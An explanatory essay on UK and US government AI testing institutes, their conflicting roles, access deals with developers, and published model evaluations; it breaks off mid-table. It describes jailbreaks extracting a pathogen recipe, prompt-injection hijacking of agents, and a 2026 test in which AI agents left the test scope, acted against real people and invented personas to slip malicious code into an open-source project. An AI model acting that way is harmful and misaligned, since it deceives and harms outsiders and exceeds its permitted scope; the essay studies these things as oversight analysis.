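# One AI testing institute with four jobs: conflicts between verification, gating, threat assessment and reassurance

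## The four jobs and what each one needs

An AI testing institute is a government body that measures what advanced AI models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Britain opened the first one, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same month and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The New York Times reported that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar bodies by spring 2026.

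People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy want an AI testing institute, but they want different things from it, and four jobs come up repeatedly. Verification means checking a developer's or state's claim or commitment so that others can rely on the result. Gating means making a model's release, or who may use it, depend on a test or review. Threat assessment means telling one's own government what rival states' models, or misused models, could do. Reassurance means giving the public grounds to believe that someone independent is checking AI systems. Britain and the United States have each relied on one small office for most of this work, although the jobs can conflict.

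### From model to report

Testers first need access to a model. British and American testers rely on voluntary access, which the developer grants by agreement and may lawfully withdraw. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, meaning that they get the model before the developer releases it. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 recruitment notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the agency that houses CAISI), describes leading companies as partners who take part "on a voluntary basis".

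Testers then measure capability by trying hard to get the model to do something dangerous or difficult. One AISI exercise is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. According to The New York Times, the institute found in spring 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's refusals. The paper's reporter watched four AISI staff ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It declined at first, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

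The developer hears about the vulnerabilities and tries to fix them. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies "report something back to us" after a fix. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies. It shares some findings only with certain agencies and companies, and publishes others. For example, it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because of its hacking ability.

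Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024) that evaluations can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. This is less of a problem for threat assessment than for gating or verification, because a threat assessor can make good use of a positive result, while anyone who must clear a model for release or certify that a state has kept below a limit needs a dependable negative one.

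Measuring is even harder for agents, AI systems that carry out long chains of actions by themselves. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the booking came out right, so a serious mistake along the way goes unnoticed unless someone examines every step the agent took.

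### Who asks for which job

Verification matters most to people who want AI development to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps that training takes). A developer planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to show its code and data to a Coalition Technical Body beforehand, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also test the finished models. If a member suspected a hidden site and the United States and China both agreed to an inspection, the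 host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

No national institute could do that alone. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which starts from the same draft, representatives of signatory countries staff the technical body, and national testing institutes are an obvious place to find them. Scher and colleagues also list steps governments could take immediately, including creating a team inside the US government to assess existing and planned models, both domestic and foreign. So even the plan for a halt starts with a team rather like CAISI, with duties closer to threat assessment than to verification. The inspectors' power to refuse a training run is already a gate, though on training rather than release.

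The clearest statement of gating is in the paper by Bengio and colleagues. They want regulators to require developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. Auditors should have "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internals as well as its answers, and should be able to train the model further to see what emerges. The developer would bear the burden of proof and submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and falsifiable claims, that the system will stay within acceptable risk. Governments would set the thresholds, have experts assess the cases and run their own evaluations. For exceptionally capable systems, they should be ready to license development or halt it. Bengio and colleagues argue that policy should not stop at company reports of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release.

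The idea is a little older. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles licensing in other high-risk industries, but it may come too late, because someone could steal or leak the model before its release. The paper reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation looks inadequate.

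Threat assessment serves a different political aim. President Trump opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Under the plan, Cybersecurity Dive reported, CAISI is to work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models. It is also to work with national security agencies to examine adversaries' AI systems in use in the American economy for backdoors (hidden means of control) and other malicious behaviour. The administration connects the two tasks in a passage that appears in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, reasoning that because America leads, the risks in its own models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". On that view, testing American models also helps predict the risks of Chinese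 ones.

The natural source for the reassurance job is AISI's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They argued that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Ministers argued that government could supply evaluations that were publicly accountable and free of commercial pressure.

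The limits that the document sets on the institute's role are just as important. The institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to designate any system "safe". The document's definition of an evaluation excludes a pass/fail test. That is honest, because a negative result proves little, but it makes reassuring the public harder. People learn that somebody competent is examining the systems, but they don't get a verdict on safety, which is probably what they most want.

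Some people favor public measurement without control over releases on principle. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They prefer policies that make society resilient to misuse over policies that try to keep powerful models in few hands, and they want governments to collect better evidence. This view fits well with an institute that measures models and publishes the results, but not with one that can veto new models.

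### Three conflicts

The texts above imply different demands on whoever does the testing. How strong each demand is remains partly a matter of judgement.

| Job | Developer goodwill | Legal power | Secrecy | Publication | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unsafe to rely on: the party under inspection may have something to hide | Essential: rights of entry and access, by treaty or statute | For trade secrets and intelligence sources | Some: other parties must be able to trust the finding | Essential, including with rivals |
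| Gating | Helpful, but the gate must hold against a refusal | Essential: power to block or restrict | For trade secrets and hazardous detail | Criteria and reasons, so that people can contest a decision | Useful |
| Threat assessment | High for unreleased domestic models; none for models that anyone can download | Little, while companies cooperate | High, often including the finding itself | Selective | Close allies at most |
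| Reassurance | High under voluntary access, though visible dependence on it does harm | Little, provided that the tester is independent | Hazardous detail only | Essential | Helpful |

All four jobs require some confidentiality for trade secrets and for dangerous details, such as a working recipe. Few people dispute this, and the contradictions between the jobs concern other requirements.

The four jobs conflict over how the tester gets access. Gating and verification need legal powers that work on an unwilling developer, while threat assessment and reassurance, as Britain and the United States have arranged them, depend on voluntary cooperation. A company that expects the tester to send it a private list of flaws has good reason to be open. If the same tester could block the product, the company would have reason to hand the model over late, impose restrictions, or involve lawyers. Voluntary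 cooperation also provides less access than a gatekeeper would want. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. A statute could compel access, and the European Union's AI Office does have legal powers, but compulsion would probably secure the model more easily than the willing help of the engineers who know it best.

Threat assessment and reassurance conflict over secrecy. An assessment of a rival's model, or of the attacks that a new domestic model makes possible, can lose much of its value once the rival reads it, because it may reveal where defences are weak. But people can be reassured only by what they can read. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

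Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft contains this tension. One article protects confidential information, and another lets the head of the technical body publish details if that may reduce the chance of human extinction. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which must keep industrial secrets and still publishes regular, detailed reports. That seems a fair precedent for trade secrets, but it helps less when the finding itself is the secret, as with a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

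The last conflict is over who abroad may see the results. The draft treaty requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. An American threat assessor, however, would be assessing Beijing. It is hard to see how one office could do both and keep its own government's trust. Allies are an intermediate case. The testing institutes have had an international network since 2024, and joint work is useful. But intelligence services commonly share material on condition that the recipient not pass it on without the originator's consent, and an institute that builds its tests on such material takes on the same restriction.

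### Why governments use one institute anyway

The most practical reason to give one institute all four jobs is the shortage of qualified people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments recruit from much the same pool on much worse terms. AISI pays up to £145,000 a year below its senior leadership, and The New York Times found that many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. A government that hires a few dozen such people will be reluctant to split them among four agencies.

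The four jobs also share equipment. A test of whether a model can help a novice with a pathogen gives the same result whether the reader is an inspector, a licensing official, an intelligence analyst or a newspaper reader. Building that test takes specialist knowledge, some of it classified, and running it takes a lot of computing power, so duplicating the work would be wasteful. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments could run evaluations on national security matters, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. It also promised the institute priority access to the national AI computing resource, which was to include the Isambard-AI cluster in Bristol.

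Developers would rather deal with one office than with many, and each additional office that handles an unreleased model is another place from which it could leak. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a bulletin on new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. The British founding document similarly describes the institute as a trusted intermediary. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival firms can tell one another, but a government body can pass information between them when it is safe to do so.

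These reasons support pooling staff and laboratories more strongly than they support pooling decisions. Several current proposals would split the jobs between bodies based roughly on this distinction.

### AISI and CAISI

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. In November he announced at an international summit at Bletchley Park that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory power. In spring 2026 it had roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence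 agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser.

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and, as SSTI reported, shifted its priorities towards serving industry as a contact point for testing. The Action Plan then gave it seventeen tasks. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. The list of duties on NIST's CAISSI page opens much like the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The duties include unclassified evaluations of American models, assessments of adversaries' systems, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That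 last duty is advocacy, which is hard to combine with a reputation for neutral testing.

CAISI's legal position is even weaker than AISI's. *Transformer*'s article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) notes that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, and that neither federal officials nor the companies have any legal duty to heed its findings. AISI also lacks direct powers, but in *Transformer*'s judgement it has more influence inside its own government. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration removed one in April 2026 within days of his arrival, and his successor resigned after a few months. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

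Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree, mainly because they count the American money differently. Transformer put CAISI's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, counting a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. It reported that AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press left out the loan, gave the American figure as $10 million a year and called that about one-eighth of the British annual budget. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, somewhat under $90 million a year from Transformer's and about $80 million from the Associated Press's, or very roughly £60 million to £67 million.

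Other British figures are totals, so comparing them with a single American year would mislead. The taskforce started with £100 million, and ministers committed to keeping its annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade if the need persisted. The New York Times puts the government money behind the institute at £360 million (about $480 million). In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records that the government included this money in that year's Budget. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, so its effect on the annual budget is unclear.

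The funding proposals with a chance of passing in Washington were smaller. In late June 2026, a House committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it when Transformer described it and gave it little chance in that Congress.

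## The British institute and the developers it depends on

AISI's access to unreleased models dates from a May 2023 meeting in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree that British officials could test their models before release, an arrangement no other government had. In June he told a technology conference in London that the companies would give "early or priority access" for research and safety. His officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but not the technical details. After the speech, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the promise covered.

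The government began by asking for the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who holds them can run the model, alter it and study its internals. The companies would not consider it. They had spent millions of dollars on keeping their models from hostile actors, and handing the weights to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. TIME reported that officials thought it far better to keep the companies friendly than to risk losing access.

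A chat interface raised a different problem, because the models would stay on the companies' computers and the companies' staff could watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company might then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log AISI's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and AISI agreed to keep classified information out of its prompts. AISI could still use secret knowledge, the main thing a government could add, to decide what to ask. Its testers would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argued that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. That is plausible, though AISI cautioned in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024 that evaluators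 need to validate such stand-ins carefully.

### Missing models in 2024

Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving AISI their latest models before release. Six months later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote in *Safety first?* (2024) that three of the four had failed to do so for their newest models. It was relying on press reports, which Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* traced to Politico. Neither article names the three. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, so Google may have been the exception. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks that were not already known.

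Also in May 2024, AISI published its first test results, which covered five publicly available models. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and some gave harmful answers even without one. Computer Weekly reported that AISI declined to name the models or their makers. The public therefore learned about the technology in general, but no company had to answer for a particular product.

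Access then improved. UK AISI had signed a partnership with its American counterpart in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Before the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June, AISI tested a nearly final copy and shared the results with the American institute. A commentary on the release on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suggested that AISI had received only very shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have advertised something deeper. It contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down. What Anthropic left out is weak evidence, but the depth of access matters because a tester who spends most of a short window getting past refusals has little time left to measure what the model can do.

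In August 2024 the American institute signed its own early-access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. TIME counted 16 models that the British AISI had tested by January 2025, at least three of them before launch. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives a total of 30 for 2023 to 2025.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

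The best-documented tests from this period are those of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, which AISI ran in late 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI). The two institutes tested each model separately and compared their methods and interpretations. They examined biology, hacking, and software and AI development in both models, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

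NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both say testers had access for "a limited period", but neither gives the number of days. UK AISI's plans from around the same time suggest how long a serious test takes. Its lightest tier, which is wholly automated, takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The standard tier adds manual work and some expert attacks but takes the same time, and the deepest tier can take several more weeks. UK AISI called these tiers an ideal end state, so they don't show how long it had with either model. To save time, it designs its experiments and drafts the form of its reports before a model arrives.

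The testers' access to the model is somewhat clearer. The report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes how staff connected the model to software that sent it a task, turned its replies into commands and ran them in an isolated virtual environment. This let staff watch what the model did step by step. They first ran practice tasks to catch technical faults that would make the model look weaker than it was, then ran the full set. NIST's summaries mention no access to weights or training data. Irving told TIME that some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour were possible only inside the companies, at least with the access AISI then had.

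The o1 test was also limited by the version that OpenAI supplied, which lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Staff built workarounds. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests, and made no claims about any other version.

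Under the published method, the institutes' own staff review the results and prepare the report. Both institutes gave the developer their initial findings before release. NIST's summaries name no outside reviewer of the text and do not mention whether Anthropic or OpenAI saw a draft. A developer's review could have legitimate uses, such as catching errors and trade secrets, but readers cannot tell whether one took place. More is known about checks on the evidence. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking tests and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tests were.

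The table gives the main published scores, with the best score among the comparison models in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) in the full report; 36% (46%) in NIST's summary |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
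| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

One row appears to contain an error. In the full report, o1 matches the best comparison model on apprentice-level hacking, but in the summary it is ten points behind. An outside reader of both texts would probably have caught this.

The scores also depend a good deal on the method. The o1 test compared o1 with the same four models that were in the Sonnet test, including Sonnet itself. Yet the best apprentice-level score among those four rose from 36% in the Sonnet test to 46% in the o1 test, and the best score for improving a machine-learning model fell from 57% to 49%. NIST does not explain the changes in its summaries. They could be due to different software around the models, different ways of counting successes, or chance, given how few tasks there were. A developer could therefore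 dispute any single score.

The safeguard results were clearer. Publicly available jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of the American institute's tests, and AISI found that attackers could routinely bypass them. AISI withheld its biology findings on both models.

The institutes published their reports after the models were released. Anthropic released Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the report followed on 19 November. For o1, the dates were 5 and 18 December. Both reports carried a disclaimer that the results should not be taken as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release.

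### The access bargain

Companies went along with this although no law made them. The arrangement is easiest to understand as an exchange.

UK AISI asks the developer for the finished model and a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. It asks for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, before and during the test, and for the company's internal results to compare with its own.

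Hurel and colleagues, writing for the defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, say the risks of lending a model include theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the test ends. They studied private evaluators rather than governments, but most of these risks would apply to a government tester too. AISI tries to reduce them by restricting information to named staff and using code names for companies and individual tests.

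The developer then hears about flaws early, while they are still easy to fix and before customers or criminals find them. Some of this information is hard to get elsewhere. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on the importance of third-party testing, and adds that national institutes hold security information that the companies lack.

Finally, a developer gets credibility. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, published with the upgraded Sonnet, presents the joint test as part of the company's "continued effort to partner with external experts". OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) uses nearly the same phrase and adds that the institutes' evaluations are "not included in this report". So at launch each company could tell customers that two governments had tested its model, but customers could not yet read the findings. The institutes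 published their disclaimer later, with their results.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how fragile the exchange is. Suppose that cooperation is worth 10 to a developer, that the institute has a 0.2 probability of finding something adverse, and that publishing the finding would cause the developer a loss of 40. The expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the developer cooperates. If an adverse finding also delays the release, causing a further loss of 30, the expected loss rises to 0.2 × (40 + 30) = 14, and the developer refuses.

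With these numbers, the developer stops cooperating if a finding costs it more than 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 in total. Publication accounts for 40 of that, so any delay costing more than 10 ends its cooperation. The last two rows of the table show ways to prevent this.

| Invented case | Chance of adverse finding | Cost of a finding | Expected cost | Developer's choice (benefit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Cooperates |
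| Publication and delay | 0.2 | 70 | 14 | Refuses |
| Delay, but the institute publishes only half of its adverse findings | 0.2 | 50 on average | 10 | Indifferent |
| Publication and delay, but shallower access | 0.1 | 70 | 7 | Cooperates |

An institute whose findings could delay a product would therefore come under pressure to publish less. This is a small example of the conflict between gating and reassurance, at least where access is voluntary. The last row is arguably more worrying. Instead of refusing access, a developer could give the testers less time or a less capable version, and so halve the chance that they find anything. It could still announce that the government had tested its model, and outsiders would struggle to tell that the test had been weakened.

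The example omits a good deal. A refusal can become a news story, as the missing models did in 2024, and damage the developer's reputation. The developer may also bear some of the cost of 40 whatever it does, because a flaw that AISI never sees can still come out after release. Early warning is most useful when there is a flaw to find, so the benefit of 10 and the probability of 0.2 are not really independent.

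Repeated dealings give a developer that expects to need AISI's help with its next model a reason to put up with one bad report, but they also give AISI, which needs access to that model, a reason to soften the report. The example also leaves out government pressure. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to bring in binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the prospect of compulsion makes voluntary cooperation more attractive. TIME noted in January 2025 that the rules had yet to appear in Parliament and that ministers had reason not to antagonise companies whose investment they wanted.

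### What AISI published in 2026

If AISI were too dependent on developers to criticise them, it would publish unwelcome findings late, without names, or not at all. Its results from May 2024 fit that description fairly well, but those from 2026 mostly do not.

Its access had widened by then. In May 2026 UK AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards and research society's resilience. Microsoft had joined the original commitments two and a half years earlier. UK AISI also published an evaluation of the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, naming the model and calling it one of the strongest it had tested.

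The April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview had a six-day turnaround, shorter than that of either joint report of 2024. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that security experts widely cited its findings.

AISI's speed and its willingness to name the model count in its favour. But the April evaluation was a rather easy test of its independence. Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, and an official finding of strong hacking ability supported that account. Publishing the finding did Anthropic little harm and may even have helped it.

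The August report is a harder test. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) describes the design. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a single hacking evaluation 122 times across seven models to compare an existing cyber range (a controlled imitation of a real network) with a new one. In this kind of task, agents must retrieve a protected piece of data. They had live internet access so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. AISI also ran them without the classifiers that normally block misuse, to measure their underlying ability.

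In 10 of the 122 runs, about 8%, an agent went outside the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to win over the maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

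Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate of nine in 43 runs, or 21%, for Anthropic's own model. By subtraction, GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for one run and the other five models for none. Such rates describe one task with safeguards off and the internet open, so they do not estimate how often a product on general sale would do the same.

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after it found the problem, and named both companies. The coverage was unflattering, judging by the title of Moon (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree when tested*. The report is the best evidence against the charge of dependence, because an institute that put its suppliers' comfort first would probably not have published so quickly or named them.

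It still isn't conclusive, because AISI may have had little choice but to disclose the incident. Its own set-up had let the agents reach the internet, strangers had received their messages, and someone had publicly called out part of the activity. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported that AISI had notified the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Anthropic and OpenAI had also recently disclosed other cases of their agents attacking outside organisations during tests, so one more did less damage than the first would have. A stronger test would be whether AISI publishes an equally damaging finding that only it and the developer know about, but outsiders cannot observe how often it withholds one.

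The incident also damaged AISI's standing. According to Eastern Eye, AISI acknowledged that it should not have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It tightened its controls and suspended further tests of Mythos. Anthropic wrote that open internet access had been standard in AISI's hacking tests until then. Developers already had reasons to worry about how outsiders handle their models, and the incident gave them a concrete example involving the most experienced government tester.

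The two continued to cooperate, although British testers lost access to new American models in September. On 23 October Anthropic published its assessment of the nine Mythos runs alongside an independent report on AISI's website.

### Who sets the terms

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised both the missing models and the voluntary system itself. It argued that developers in such a system decide which model the testers see, when and on what conditions, and that an evaluation that depends on those choices cannot assure the public that a product is safe.

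On the choice of model, the 2024 reports suggest that companies could break a public commitment with no penalty beyond bad press. The Ada Lovelace Institute had also warned of a subtler problem, a "bait-and-switch" in which a company supplies one version for testing and sells another that behaves differently. With OpenAI's o1, the institutes tested an early version. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, and the institutes disclosed the difference, but they could not say how the released model would have scored.

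UK AISI said that testers need "sufficient time" and often work under pressure because release is imminent. It was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final model but available sooner. That would give testers more time but make it harder to know whether their results apply to the released version.

AISI never got the model weights it first asked for, and in 2026 it was still working without information about training. Irving told TIME that AISI would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if its work required them. He acknowledged that AISI was constrained by wanting to "preserve" its relationships with labs, which he said was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

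The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed legislation that would compel access to models and training data and let AISI and other regulators block releases. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that fees on the industry might have to cover some of the cost. The European Union's AI Office is the closest existing example of a body with compulsory access.

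AISI replies that cooperation gets flaws fixed. In *Early lessons* it described itself as a "constructive partner" whose reports on specific attacks let developers strengthen their safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads its attacks on safeguards, told The New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us." AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had been an early investor in Anthropic but sold his stake after he joined, which removed one obvious financial conflict.

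But most of the evidence for that reply comes from AISI. TIME found in early 2025 that the institute often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. By May 2026, according to The New York Times, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Developers may still be making real repairs, since each new model brings new weaknesses and AISI's attacks improve as well, or the repairs may fail as soon as someone tries a slightly different attack. Repeated tests of the same safeguard before and after a fix would help to distinguish these explanations if they were published with the developer's name and without the hazardous details.

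## American reports on Chinese models

CAISI rarely has to negotiate for access to a Chinese model. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release leading models with open weights, so anyone can download them, run them and publish the results, and the developer can't withdraw the model or ask for a less critical report. The Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models, and CAISI published at least five evaluations of them between September 2025 and July 2026, one jointly with AISI.

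### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The first report came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including private ones it had built with academic institutions and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

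CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

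DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. This finding is useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but a test that covers only Beijing's positions can't measure how American models handle subjects that are sensitive in Washington.

In December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. The table gives the report's main scores as percentages.

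| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Hacking: Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Knowledge, several languages: MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
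| Science: GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. Most of the benchmark results fit that judgment, though K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench. It did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, and worse than gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

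CAISI tested for censorship by asking questions in four languages and measuring how many CCP talking points the answers agreed with. K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set since September, so it warned readers not to compare these scores directly with the earlier ones. The December report had no results on hijacking or jailbreaks. Neither it nor NIST's September announcement gave the gap between the countries in months.

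### The eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

In its report of 1 May on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Seven are public. The other two are PortBench, CAISI's internal test of rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language, and a set of ARC-AGI-2 abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish. These two are harder to train for because developers shouldn't have seen the questions.

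| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
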